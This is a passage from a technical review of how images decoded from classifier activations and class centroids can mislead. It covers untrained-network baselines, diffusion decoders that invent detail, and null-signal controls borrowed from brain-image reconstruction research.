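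At the last layer the order reverses, and the gap is wider for a ResNet, with 39% on ClaDec's pictures and 51% on the reference's. This is awkward for a measure of faithfulness, because the last layer completely determines the decision. Its code has one number per class, and the highest is the classifier's answer. The classifiers were right on more than 45% of the photographs, so reading the answer straight from the VGG network's code would be more accurate than the new network, which achieved 31% from the pictures. Decoding therefore lost, or at least obscured, information in the code that the decision used.

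The reversal also depends on the set-up. *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports 90.4% on ClaDec's pictures and 84.5% on the reference's for the last layer of a smaller VGG-style network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. In the later version, with a deeper network and different training, the figures are 90.5% and 91.7%. Most of the change is in the reference's figure, so the judgement of the classifier's explanation can reverse because the baseline improved.

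### Adding the classifier's own judgement

In the basic method, the layers after the chosen one have no influence on the picture. Schneider and Vlachos give them some by changing the decoder's loss to

(1 − α) ‖x − x̂‖² + α L(C(x̂), y)

where x̂ is the decoded picture, C is the complete frozen classifier, y is the correct class, and L is large when the classifier gives that class a low probability. With α = 0 this is the original loss. As α rises, the decoder has more reason to draw whatever makes the classifier answer correctly. With α = 1, it has no reason to make the picture resemble the input at all.

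At α = 1, the clothing pictures became black and white patterns that people could not recognise. Yet a new classifier trained on these patterns was right 90.3% of the time for VGG, compared with 88.2% when trained on the recognisable pictures at α = 0. For ResNet, the figures were 91.2% and 89.8%. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that a larger α makes the pictures more faithful to the model but harder to understand.

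The decoder may instead have learned to mark each class with a pattern that the classifier happens to assign to that class. Such a pattern shows an input that triggers a given answer, but it doesn't show what the classifier responds to in real handbags. High accuracy on decoded pictures means only that they contain information about the class in some form.

Intermediate values of α are harder to interpret. As α grows, the handles of decoded handbags become more uniform, and Schneider and Vlachos suggest that the pictures move towards a "prototype" in the network. The classifier influences those handles because its later layers now contribute to the loss, but the researcher determines how uniform they look by choosing α.

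### An untrained classifier

The most revealing experiment replaces the trained classifier with one whose weights are still random. Schneider and Vlachos decoded the last convolutional layer of a Fashion-MNIST classifier at several stages of its training, and trained a new decoder on the layer's outputs at each stage.

| Epochs of classifier training | Classifier's accuracy | Loss, ClaDec | Loss, reference | Accuracy on ClaDec pictures | Accuracy on reference pictures |
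|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.445 | 3.333 | 85.0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50.6% | 6.417 | 3.300 | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 6.608 | 3.299 | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| 16 | 90.2% | 6.233 | 3.334 | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| 64 | 90.4% | 6.081 | 3.341 | 89.5% | 88.9% |

The untrained network could not distinguish classes such as shoes and shirts, but its codes produced more accurate pictures than the fully trained network's codes did, with a loss of 5.445 compared with 6.081. A new classifier reached 85% accuracy when trained on the untrained network's pictures and 89.5% when trained on the trained network's pictures, while guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Information that a decoder can recover from a code is therefore not necessarily information that the classifier has learned or uses.

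Schneider and Vlachos explain this with random projections. Suppose an encoder multiplies an image by a random matrix R with k rows, whose entries have mean zero and variance 1/k. For two images x and x′, the expected value of ‖Rx − Rx′‖² is exactly ‖x − x′‖². If the entries are normally distributed, ‖Rx − Rx′‖² typically deviates from this value by a fraction √(2/k) of it, or about 9% for the 256 numbers in this layer. Garments that differ in their pixels therefore have codes that differ by roughly as much, and a decoder can learn to turn the codes back into images. Real layers aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide to what they preserve.

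The consequence for class averages is direct in the linear case, because

(1/n) Σ R x_i = R x̄

where x̄ is the pixel average of the class. The centroid is simply the code of the pixel average. If all the trousers in a data set look much alike, their average looks like trousers, and a decoder should be able to draw recognisable trousers from an untrained network's centroid. Schneider and Vlachos didn't decode centroids, but anyone who offers one as an explanation could run this check by resetting the encoder's weights, training a new decoder and averaging the same images. Any feature that looks the same in both pictures needs no learning to explain it.

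Larger photographs gave a similar result. He, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, trained decoders on the layers of a VGG network with random weights and of the same network trained to classify photographs. The random network gave much lower reconstruction losses on 5,000 held-out photographs, and its advantage grew in deeper layers. They conclude that training discards information that isn't needed for classification. For AlexNet, the difference at the one layer they compared was very small. Their deepest VGG layer has 115,200 numbers for an image of 154,587, so it can hold a lot of detail. The clothing experiment is more demanding because its 256 numbers are a quarter of the 1,024 pixels.

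This effect doesn't require a trained decoder. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) searches for an image whose code matches the original's, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, and reports better pictures for an untrained VGG than for a trained one, especially in higher layers. From the fifth pooling layer of the trained network, the method could rarely recover even an object's contours. No decoder had learned what photographs usually look like, so much of the detail must have been in the random codes.

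The untrained network also shows a weakness in the rule for attributing distortions. Its loss exceeds the reference's by 2.112, and the rule would attribute the distortions behind this gap to the classifier, although the classifier has learned nothing. After full training the gap is 2.740, so the gap before training was already 77% as large. Some of the gap probably arises because the reference's encoder and decoder are trained together, so the encoder can adapt its code to what the decoder handles well, while ClaDec's decoder has to work with a fixed code. Schneider and Vlachos note that several garments decoded from the untrained network had altered shapes or details, which a viewer following the rule would take as clues to how the classifier represents clothes.

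The trained network's pictures still have some value, because training changed what they carried. On ClaDec's pictures, the new classifier's accuracy started 3.6 points below the reference figure and ended 0.6 points above it. The control can also clearly separate trained from untrained models when researchers measure something other than reconstruction. Random weights preserve a good deal of information but rarely arrange it so that a single internal number has a single meaning. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches language models for individual internal numbers that respond to words with a shared meaning. In two of three models with random weights, none of 175 candidates reached the required score. In the third, 11 did, but an unsupervised search of that model found only one feature, and the words it responded to had nothing in common.

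Agreement between networks needs the same control. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) looks for dimensions that recur across 162 trained vision models and compares them with noise, with the images' pixels and with untrained versions of all 79 architectures. The untrained networks shared structure with one another, but it differed strongly from that of the trained networks. Two classifiers may give the same decoded centroid for threes because they have learned the same thing, or just because they were given the same images.

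### The girl redrawn as a white woman

Schneider and Vlachos decoded a CIFAR-100 photograph of a Black girl from successive layers of a ResNet classifier. Between the fourth- and third-from-last layers, her fluffy hair changed to a style more common in the training data. Her skin became lighter one layer later, and the picture from the last layer showed a white woman. The pictures decoded from the reference autoencoder stayed broadly similar to the original, so by the rule all these changes are due to the classifier. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier doesn't use less common looks, such as fluffy hair, to identify the person.

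The classifier's code may well have lost her hair and skin colour. If so, the decoder filled in a skin colour from its own training data, as with the yellow bus. Suppose the code retains only that the picture shows a young person's face, and that among the decoder's training images with such a code, 90% show light skin with a brightness of 0.8 and 10% show dark skin with a brightness of 0.3. The decoder does best by drawing the average, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If the proportions were reversed, it would draw 0.35. The classifier and its code are the same in both cases, but only the first decoder would turn a dark-skinned girl into a light-skinned one.

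The reference autoencoder can't reveal this tendency, because its code keeps the girl's skin colour and its decoder never has to fill it in. The comparison controls for distortions that arise even when the code is good, such as blur from a small code or a weak decoder. It doesn't control for what the decoder adds when information is missing, and a classifier's code probably lacks more information than the reference's code does.

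The linear example behaves the same way once the two numbers are correlated. If the model reads only x₂, the best linear decoder draws x₁ as

x₂ · Cov(x₁, x₂) / Var(x₂)

When x₁ and x₂ have a covariance of 2 in the decoder's training data and x₂ has a variance of 1, the decoder outputs 2x₂ for x₁. If the covariance were −2, it would output −2x₂. The model has never used x₁, but the decoded output shows x₁ varying with x₂ as if the model had used both.

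To separate the detail the code lost from what the decoder put in its place, one could keep the classifier frozen and train a second decoder on images with a different mix of hair and skin colours. If the girl's decoded skin changes, its lightness came from the decoder's data. If it stays light, the code may still contain information that indicates light skin, which one could test by training a simple classifier to predict skin colour from the codes. The change from girl to woman could reflect the classifier's own mistake, because it misclassified this photograph and the last layer's code consists of its class scores.

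Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, report a related case in a network that classifies by learned class means. Their decoded prototype for smiling faces looks female, which they take as a possible sign of bias or of imbalance in the data. Their decoder receives the class label as well as the code, so the female look could come from the mean, which the classifier uses, or from the decoder's association between the label "smiling" and women. Decoding the same mean with the label "not smiling" would help distinguish the two.

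People who see such pictures may not be able to apply the rule. Schneider and Vlachos asked 59 people, most of them unfamiliar with deep learning, to compare clothing pictures with ClaDec's versions, which the instructions described as the images seen through an AI classifier. They left out the reference pictures to avoid overloading participants and because the reference autoencoder distorted these images only slightly. They judged 98% of the 295 answers valid, meaning that the answers described visible differences. Only about 1% mentioned artefacts introduced by the AI. The study shows that people can describe the changes, but without the reference pictures, participants could not tell whether the classifier or the decoder had caused them.

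### Returning the picture to the classifier

An obvious way to check a decoded image is to run it through the model and see whether the prediction stays the same. Tsutsumi and colleagues did this with their model, which sorts jawbones into seven animal families. They decoded each jaw's code, ran the resulting image through the model and compared the predicted family with the true one. Accuracy fell by only a few percent across ten tuned models, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.160), so they concluded that reconstruction had succeeded.

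The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that accuracy didn't fall. With ten results on each side, a test of this kind would miss a real drop of one standard deviation almost half the time. The classes are also uneven, with 87 of the 147 jaws belonging to one family of monkeys. A decoder that drew a typical jaw from that family every time would still score 59% if the test set had the same proportions.

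A larger problem is that a picture can pass the test by conveying only the class. A decoder that stored one stock image per family could pass with no loss of accuracy, provided the model recognised the stock images, but it would show nothing about the individual jaw or what that jaw's code contained. The black and white clothing patterns are a more extreme case. At α = 1, the decoder was trained only to make the classifier answer correctly, so it learned to produce pictures that pass this test but that no person can recognise.

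The check also misses anything the classifier ignores. For example, the greyscale classifier will accept a school bus in any colour of the same brightness, so a picture with an invented yellow passes.

A failure also has several possible explanations. The classifier may reject a picture because the decoder left out something important, or because the picture is blurry and the classifier was trained only on sharp images. Testing the classifier on the reference's pictures as well would help distinguish these. If it rejects both sets, blur is a plausible cause. If it rejects only ClaDec's, the code or its decoder has lost something the classifier needs.

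A stricter version compares the classifier's confidence as well as its answer. In Haselhoff and colleagues' method, a user requests a certain confidence, say 0.8 for "smiling", and the decoder produces an altered version of the image. They call the method consistent if the classifier gives the decoded image roughly the requested confidence. They also add a term to the training loss that rewards consistency, so good agreement is partly a result of training for it.

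For a decoded centroid, one can go further and encode the picture again, then measure

‖f(g(c)) − c‖

If the centroid of the sevens has 0.5 at the crossbar position but the half-dark bar in its decoded picture encodes to 0.7, the classifier may still output "7", but it encodes the picture as a seven with a full crossbar. The picture then misrepresents the centroid even though it passes the check on the answer. Schneider and Vlachos used a similar idea in training, rewarding their decoder for pictures whose code matched the original code. They report that this gave meaningful pictures, though new classifiers learned less from them. Even a perfect match would not expose the yellow bus, because the bus has the same code whatever its colour.

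### Planting a rule

All these tests are weakened because researchers don't know what the model has really learned. They can avoid this problem by labelling the training data according to a known rule, checking that the model follows it, and then seeing whether the explanation reveals it.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) applies this to methods that explain a network by generating images. The researchers planted 12 hidden triggers in an image classifier. One trigger, a patch showing a strawberry, made the network classify a photograph of a red wolf as a goose in 92.0% of cases. The researchers tested whether the generated images helped to identify the triggers. A decoded centroid would probably fail this test whichever decoder was used, because the average would give the trigger little or no weight. If 10 of the 1,000 images in the average for "goose"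 are wolves with strawberries, the patch has a weight of 1% and won't be visible. If the average includes only images that people labelled as geese, the patch may have no weight.

The method works only if the model has learned the rule. In the same benchmark, a fork appearing naturally in a photograph was meant to trigger the answer "cicada", but it did so in only 30.8% of cases. An explanation of "cicada" that shows no fork could therefore be accurate for such a network. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) scores methods that explain a prediction by showing training examples. Its score is the share of those examples to which the planted rule applies, and it explicitly assumes that researchers have checked after training that the model learned the rule. *AIDE* (2024) uses three measures for this check, including accuracy on test cases covered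 by the rule. Two of its rules label messages as spam if they are in French, or if they are under 30 characters and contain a question mark.

The same issue arises with language models when researchers state the rule in the instructions instead of training it in. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), four larger models followed planted rules in 88.4% to 96.5% of cases. In the remaining cases, a test would compare the explanation with a rule that the model had broken.

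A model that follows the rule may also have learned something else, such as a quirk of the backgrounds. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) avoids this by setting a network's weights by hand, so that the correct explanation follows from the construction. But a hand-built network may organise its codes differently from a trained one, and decoded centroids depend on those codes.

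In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021), Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues test a decoder-based method on a benchmark with two smile classifiers, one biased by gender and one unbiased. The method changes a face's latent code until the classifier's prediction for the decoded picture changes. If the classifier relies on gender, some of these pictures should show a different gender instead of a different smile. Because the search uses the classifier's predictions at every step, the two classifiers can lead to different pictures even though the same autoencoder decodes them. By contrast, averaging the codes of the same labelled images and decoding the result would give the same picture for both classifiers.

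### Two rules for the same images

The benchmarks so far score other kinds of explanation, but the design extends easily to decoded centroids from a classifier's own codes. One would train two networks on the same images under different rules and check whether their decoded centroids differ. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained such networks but didn't decode pictures from them. Each of their images shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained copies of AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify these images by shape, texture or colour, then trained linear classifiers to predict all three features from the networks' codes.

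The two networks' centroids should be averaged over the same images. If each centroid instead covers one of its own network's classes, the shape network gives an average of triangles in all colours and the colour network gives an average of red objects in all shapes. The decoded pictures would then differ even if the two networks had identical codes. The images should also be alike in the features under test, for example all red triangles. Averaging triangles of mixed colours could produce a neutral colour in both networks, as it could with the red and blue cars.

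Suppose half the objects are red and half are blue, and the red channel is 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones. If the colour network's codes keep colour and the shape network's codes drop it entirely, red triangles decode to 1 for the colour network and 0.5 for the shape network. This difference would show that the picture depends on what the network has learned.

In practice the difference may be smaller. Hermann and Lampinen found that training weakened the features a network didn't need, but the linear classifiers could still predict them better than chance. Suppose the shape network's codes point to the right colour four times out of five. An optimal decoder draws a red value of 0.8 when they point to red and 0.2 when they point to blue, so red triangles decoded one by one have an average of

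0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

They would look somewhat red, although the network has learned to classify by shape alone.

An untrained network should be part of this experiment. Hermann and Lampinen could predict colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer before any training, so a decoder could draw the triangles in full red from the untrained network, just as it could from the colour network. The red in the colour network's picture would then be no evidence of learning. The faded red in the shape network's picture would be better evidence, because training must have weakened a feature that the random weights had preserved.

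The experiment also needs several networks trained under each rule, because two networks that follow the same rule can have different codes. Hermann and Lampinen measured how similarly two networks arrange the same images, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.624 for pairs trained on shape and 0.408 for pairs trained on texture. Two untrained networks reached 0.619. If the decoded centroids of two texture networks differ from each other as much as from a shape network's, we can't tell from them which rule a network learned. The test could also succeed for colour and fail for texture, because squared-error decoders blur fine patterns such as stripes.

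Finally, the known rule has to classify at least some of the images differently from its rivals. When shape and colour predicted the class equally well, Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured colour, and shape was sometimes harder to predict from their codes than before training. If every red object in such a data set were a triangle, a decoder trained on the same images would learn to draw a red triangle even from a code that kept only the colour. The decoded centroid would be a clear red triangle, wrongly suggesting that the code also contained shape. Training the decoder on images in which shape and colour vary independently would prevent this, because a code that kept only colour would then decode to a blurred mixture of shapes.

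## Decoders that can invent detail

Given the centroid of the sevens, a squared-error decoder may draw a half-dark crossbar, which looks odd enough for a viewer to notice that something is wrong. A generative decoder, trained to produce realistic pictures, draws a full crossbar or none. Its picture looks better, but it comes from the same centroid and lacks the oddity that would have alerted the viewer.

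### How noise turns into detail

In training, a diffusion model learns to estimate a real image from a copy with random noise added. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At every step, a diffusion decoder also receives a latent code, which steers the result.

Training typically uses squared error, which normally leads to blur. The pictures come out sharp because of the starting noise. Write x = 1 for a seven with a crossbar and x = −1 for a seven without one, and suppose that both are equally common and that the code doesn't determine which it is. The network receives the noisy value y = x + σξ, where ξ is standard normal noise. Its best estimate of the bar's darkness, from 0 to 1, is

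1/(1 + e^(−2y/σ²))

Suppose y is 0.5. When the noise is strong, with σ = 2, the estimate is 0.56, close to the half-dark bar. When it is weak, with σ = 0.5, the same y gives 0.98. Early in the process the estimate is therefore almost an average, but the noise happens to favour a bar slightly, and the later steps turn this slight preference into a full bar. Different starting noise would give a plain seven from the same code. (Real models also rescale the image between steps.)

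So whether this seven has a bar is a matter of chance. Dosovitskiy and Brox could use blur to measure how much a layer discards, but a single picture from a diffusion decoder doesn't show this. To find out, someone would have to decode the same code many times and count how often the bar appears.

### Diffusion pictures of a classifier's features

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) builds diffusion decoders for three image classifiers. Each decoder combines a frozen pretrained diffusion model, MiniSD, with a trainable branch that uses the classifier's features to steer the removal of noise. The features come from the last layer that still records where things are in the image. In ResNet50, this layer has a 7×7 grid with 2,048 numbers per cell, or 100,352 numbers. The aim is to produce a natural image that the classifier represents in the same way as the original, even if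 the two images differ.

To check the decoder, Neukirch and colleagues ran 10,000 decoded pictures back through the classifier. They measured the cosine similarity between the resulting features and those of the original photographs (1 means the same direction), and checked whether the classifier's top answer stayed the same. They repeated the top-answer check using decoders that received only pooled features (each number averaged over the whole grid). They also used MiniSD to generate pictures from the name of a class and its broader category, without any features.

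| Classifier | Cosine similarity, full features | Same answer, full features | Same answer, pooled features | Correct answer, class name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 22% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 18% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 23% | 72% |

The last column isn't strictly comparable, because it measures agreement with the named class rather than with the classifier's answer to an original photograph. Even so, for ResNet50, pictures drawn from a class name produced about as much agreement as pictures decoded from 100,352 numbers. Agreement on the answer is therefore weak evidence that the details of a picture came from the features. Cosine similarity tests more of the picture, but it also needs a baseline, such as the similarity for pictures drawn from class names.

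The pooled results are a reason for caution about decoded centroids, because a centroid calculated just before ResNet50's final layer would be an average of lists of pooled features. The final layer receives only these features, so they completely determine its answer. Yet the pictures decoded from them led to the same answer only 22% of the time, even though they looked fairly natural. They scored 26 on the FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for more realistic sets. Neukirch and colleagues give about 29 for the diffusion model with class names and call that good quality.

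Another check used one classifier to label pictures decoded from another's features. On pictures decoded from ResNet50's features, SwinV2's predictions matched 65% of the time and ResNet50's matched 63%. Neukirch and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness. It also suggests that what makes these pictures recognisable is not specific to ResNet50.

Pictures decoded from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 features reproduced colours and fine details, while those from ResNet50 usually had the right content and layout but less accurate colours and textures. The same frozen diffusion model generated all of them, so the features probably account for much of this difference, although each classifier also had its own trained branch and input size.

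Neukirch and colleagues also mixed the features of two photographs and decoded the mixture. The decoded picture's features typically matched the mixture worst when both photographs had equal weight. They take this as a sign that averaging two feature maps is "in general not a well-defined operation", though some mixtures sensibly combined a bird from one photograph with a landscape from the other. A class centroid averages the features of hundreds or thousands of images, and a diffusion decoder would probably still turn it into a natural-looking picture.

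To see what part of the features represents, they shrink that part to a quarter of its size and decode the original and altered features from the same starting noise. They repeat this with five noise draws and take the median difference at each pixel, which reduces the influence of chance. The same technique could work for a decoded centroid. If moving the centroid of the sevens along the crossbar direction adds a bar under most noise draws, the bar depends on the code.

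### Colours that go against the decoder's habits

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for a range of image encoders on 115,000 photographs. They trained with squared error, which makes the pictures blurrier but gives the decoder less opportunity to invent detail. They mainly compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with captions, while SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions and predict hidden parts of images, among other tasks. The researchers measured how closely the decoded pictures resembled the originals, using both CLIP (an older network that matches images with text) and SigLIP2 itself. By both measures, pictures decoded from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals at all four image sizes. The decoders had the same design, so the difference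 most likely comes from the encoders, although SigLIP2 was also trained on text in more languages.

Their most informative test swaps the red and blue channels of photographs. From 1,024 images and their swapped versions, they estimated a single matrix Q that turns each original feature vector f into the corresponding swapped one, f*, by minimising

Σ ‖Qf − f*‖², with QᵀQ = I

They then applied Q to the features of new photographs and decoded the result. The decoded pictures had swapped colours and looked almost identical to pictures decoded from photographs whose colours had really been swapped.

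The decoder was trained on ordinary photographs, in which skies are usually blue, which made this result less likely. Its training also made no use of the swap, and its training images were different from those used to find Q. The result is therefore good evidence that the features record colour and that the decoder draws the colour they record. The same test would show that the decoder had invented the yellow of the school bus. If a classifier averages the three colour channels before its first layer, a yellow bus and its swapped, cyan version have the same code, and the decoder would draw both in yellow.

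Even a linear step before the decoder can supply missing detail. Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted a linear map from the features of greyscale photographs to those of the colour originals. Decoding the mapped features gave plausible colours for skin, grass and sky. They see this as a sign that the feature space reflects knowledge of the world, but the map could have learned these typical colours from the pairs it was fitted to. It worked well only for things whose colour hardly varies.

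Allakhverdov and colleagues warn that a decoder can produce implausible pictures from regions of the feature space that its training data covered poorly. A class average may lie in such a region.

### Pictures reconstructed from brain recordings

The most developed tests for invented detail come from neuroscience. A person looks at photographs while a scanner measures activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. A regression maps the voxel values to the latent code of an image model, and a generator turns the code into a picture. Decoding a classifier follows the same steps from signal to code to picture, but here researchers know which photograph the person saw.

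In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two diffusion-based methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both had produced impressive pictures on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has 30,000 brain samples per person. But the dataset's image captions form only about 40 clusters, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and the test images come from the same clusters as the training images.

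Shirakawa and colleagues then tried both methods on Deeprecon, a smaller dataset whose test photographs belong to categories absent from training. The pictures still looked realistic, but they resembled the originals much less. When people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures that had little to do with the shapes. An older method without a text-guided diffusion model, iCNN, gave recognisable results on both datasets. (iCNN and Deeprecon come from the same research group as this critique.)

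The regression explains part of the failure. Let X hold the voxel values for the training photographs and Y their latent codes. For a new voxel pattern x, the regression predicts

ŷ = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x = Σ_i m_i y_i

so every prediction is a weighted sum of training codes. If the only training codes were one for giraffes and one for aeroplanes, a person looking at a black cross would still produce some mixture of the two, and the generator would turn it into a realistic picture. Shirakawa and colleagues call this confinement "output dimension collapse". In their simulations, a large training set with few clusters still failed on new clusters, while a set of the same size spread over more clusters succeeded. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the dimension of the code.

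To test this on real recordings, they removed one cluster at a time from the training data. The predicted codes for images from that cluster then often landed in other clusters, and accuracy at identifying the right cluster frequently fell to 0%. A common, easier measure is how often a prediction lies closer to the true image than to one other test image. This often stayed above chance, so it would not have revealed the failure.

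In their most striking test, they removed the brain signal by shuffling each voxel's values across the test images, independently of the other voxels, so that no pattern belonged to any photograph. They then followed the selection procedure of the StableDiffusionReconstruction study, which generated five pictures per test image and kept the one most similar to the original. This still gave convincing pictures, because the selection used the original photograph and so supplied the information that the shuffled data lacked. Brain-Diffuser did not select pictures in this way, so this particular criticism doesn't apply to it.

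### A bottleneck, a floor and a ceiling

In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the brain signal such methods need. They inserted a linear bottleneck that compresses the voxel values to L numbers, trained it to give the best possible reconstructions, and varied L. With L = 50, Brain-Diffuser kept 75% to 100% of its original score, depending on the measure, although it normally receives about 14,000 voxel values. About 16 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in those 50 numbers.

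They also calculated a floor and a ceiling. For the floor, they trained and ran the method on random numbers instead of brain data. For the ceiling, they gave the generator the true latent codes of the photographs, as if the regression were perfect. On a similarity score based on CLIP, Brain-Diffuser's floor was about 0.48 and its ceiling about 0.88. One can place a score between them by calculating

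(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0.68 is only halfway between the scores for random input and a perfect code. On SSIM, which measures similarity in image structure, the whole range runs from 0.15 to 0.30.

A small L in the bottleneck result doesn't prove that the generator invented the rest of the picture, because fifty well-chosen numbers can describe much of a photograph and neighbouring voxels are partly redundant. The floor is more direct evidence, because its pictures contain no information from the brain.

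### What a convincing picture is worth as evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, put the argument in terms of a likelihood ratio:

Pr(convincing | true) / Pr(convincing | not true)

"True" here means that the picture carries information from the target, such as the brain activity. Multiplying the odds before seeing the picture by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. In their running example, the numerator is 0.9 and the generator produces a convincing picture without the target 2% of the time. The ratio is 0.9/0.02 = 45, which raises even odds to a probability of 98%. If a better generator produces convincing pictures without the target 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and even odds rise only to 60%, even though the picture may look just as good.

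Selection has the same effect. If each attempt has a 2% chance of convincing people without the target, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts does so is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

and the ratio drops from 45 to 2.7.

Kamitani and Shirakawa also argue that improving a picture's appearance can't add evidence, because a decoder can at best preserve the information in the recorded data. So if the noise determined whether a crossbar was drawn, a sharper crossbar from the same centroid gives no more information about the classifier.

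They prefer tests of discrimination to judgements of realism. In their illustration, genuine and spurious reconstructions look realistic 95% and 90% of the time, a ratio of only 1.06. If the task is to pick the true image out of 100 candidates, the figures might be 90% and 1%, a ratio of 90. But the alternatives have to be hard. Suppose a method recovers only the category of an image, without error, and people compare its picture with the true image and one random alternative. With ten equally common categories, the expected score is

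0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 95%

although the picture contains nothing about the individual image.

Several good pictures from one decoder are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the results may be correlated. For n results with correlation ρ between them, Kamitani and Shirakawa calculate an effective number of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). If the ten decoded digits from one decoder had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 1.8 independent results.

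### Running the null-signal control on a centroid

The denominator of the likelihood ratio has to be measured, and this is the purpose of a null-signal control. The researcher runs the whole procedure, including any selection of pictures, on codes stripped of information about the target. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct what people imagine, express the result as a difference:

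average score with real data − average score with null data

The share of the method's success that depends on the signal is this amount divided by how far the real score exceeds chance. They propose the measure but say that nobody has yet validated it on independent data.

Copying the voxel shuffle directly would fail for a centroid, because shuffling each of the 40 numbers independently among the 5,500 threes leaves every number's average unchanged. The shuffled codes might combine the top of one three with the bottom of another, but their centroid would be the same, and so would its decoded picture (given the same starting noise, if the decoder is a diffusion model). A decoded centroid therefore provides no evidence about which features occur together in a class.

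The shuffle has to extend across all ten digits. Averages of 5,500 shuffled codes will be almost identical for every digit, because their random variation is about 74 times smaller than that of single codes. The researcher decodes these averages with the unchanged decoder and asks viewers whether each image shows a clear, natural digit. If they say yes to 90% of the real decoded centroids and 60% of the decoded shuffled averages, clarity has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

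This control removes all information about the class. It is harder to tell whether the picture shows anything beyond the class. Zhang and colleagues recommend a second null from within the same category, which for brain data is the response to a different image of that category. For centroids, one can pair each training image with the code of another image of the same digit and train a new decoder on these pairs. The code then identifies the digit but gives no other information about the image to be drawn. A squared-error decoder would learn to draw the pixel average of each digit, while a diffusion decoder would draw a sharp, typical example. If a feature of the original decoded 3 also appears in these pictures, a decoder can produce it without any information from the code beyond the digit's identity.

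The score must measure the feature that the claim is about. If viewers only have to name the digit, the original decoder and the decoder trained on mismatched pairs might both score 100%, a difference of zero. The researcher could instead make separate centroids for flat-topped and round-topped threes and ask viewers which picture belongs to which group. If viewers are right 80% of the time with the original decoder and 50% with the one trained on mismatched pairs, the difference is 30 percentage points. Because guessing would also score 50%, all of the success above chance depends on information in the codes about the shape of the top.

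### Running the recovery check

The recovery check tests the generator alone by giving it the true latent code of a known image to see whether it reproduces the image. When Shirakawa and colleagues did this, the two diffusion methods returned pictures with similar content but a different appearance, so even perfect decoding of brain activity could not have reproduced what people saw. iCNN returned close matches. In Brain-Diffuser, the features used for the rough initial image also recovered the original well, and the large deviations came from the CLIP features that guide the diffusion model.

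A class centroid has no original image to compare with its decoded image, so the check can't use the centroid itself. Zhang and colleagues face the same problem with imagined pictures and recommend running the check on pictures that people actually saw. For the digits, this means encoding and decoding scans that the decoder hasn't trained on, preferably some whose codes lie near the centroid. If a held-out three is decoded as a different but equally clean three, the details of the decoded centroid are unreliable too.

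Passing this test isn't enough, because the centroid may lie in a gap between real codes. The researcher can extend the test with artificial classes whose centroids correspond to known pictures. If a class consists of identical copies of one scan, its centroid is that scan's code, so the decoder should return the scan. The researcher can then shift the copies slightly, add other scans of the same digit, and encode each decoded picture again to measure how far its code is from the centroid. If that distance grows while the pictures stay sharp, the decoder is filling the gap from its training data.

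These controls are still uncommon even in brain research. Zhang and colleagues checked ten studies on decoding imagined pictures and related problems. One study fully reported the kind of null-signal control they propose, five partly reported one, and none reported a recovery check.

### Limits of the analogy

Brain recordings are noisy and incomplete, so the main danger with them is that too little signal reaches the generator. A researcher can read a network's codes exactly, but a classifier's code may contain plenty of information that the classifier never learned to use, as the untrained networks showed. A decoded centroid could therefore easily pass the null-signal control and still reveal nothing about the classifier's decisions.

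Output dimension collapse also doesn't transfer directly to a decoder trained on a classifier's codes. It arises in the regression between brain activity and the image model's codes, a step such a decoder doesn't need. The range of its training images can still limit the decoder, but that is a property of the decoder itself and has to be tested separately.

The likelihood ratio also depends on what "not true" means. Shuffled codes, codes that identify only the class and codes from an untrained network give different denominators, so a single ratio for "decoded centroids" would be meaningless. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept this and ask researchers to state which alternative they measured. They also acknowledge that their main example comes from their own earlier work. BrainBits, by a separate group, supports the same general conclusion that a strong generator can make a small contribution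 from the brain look large.

### Descriptions in words

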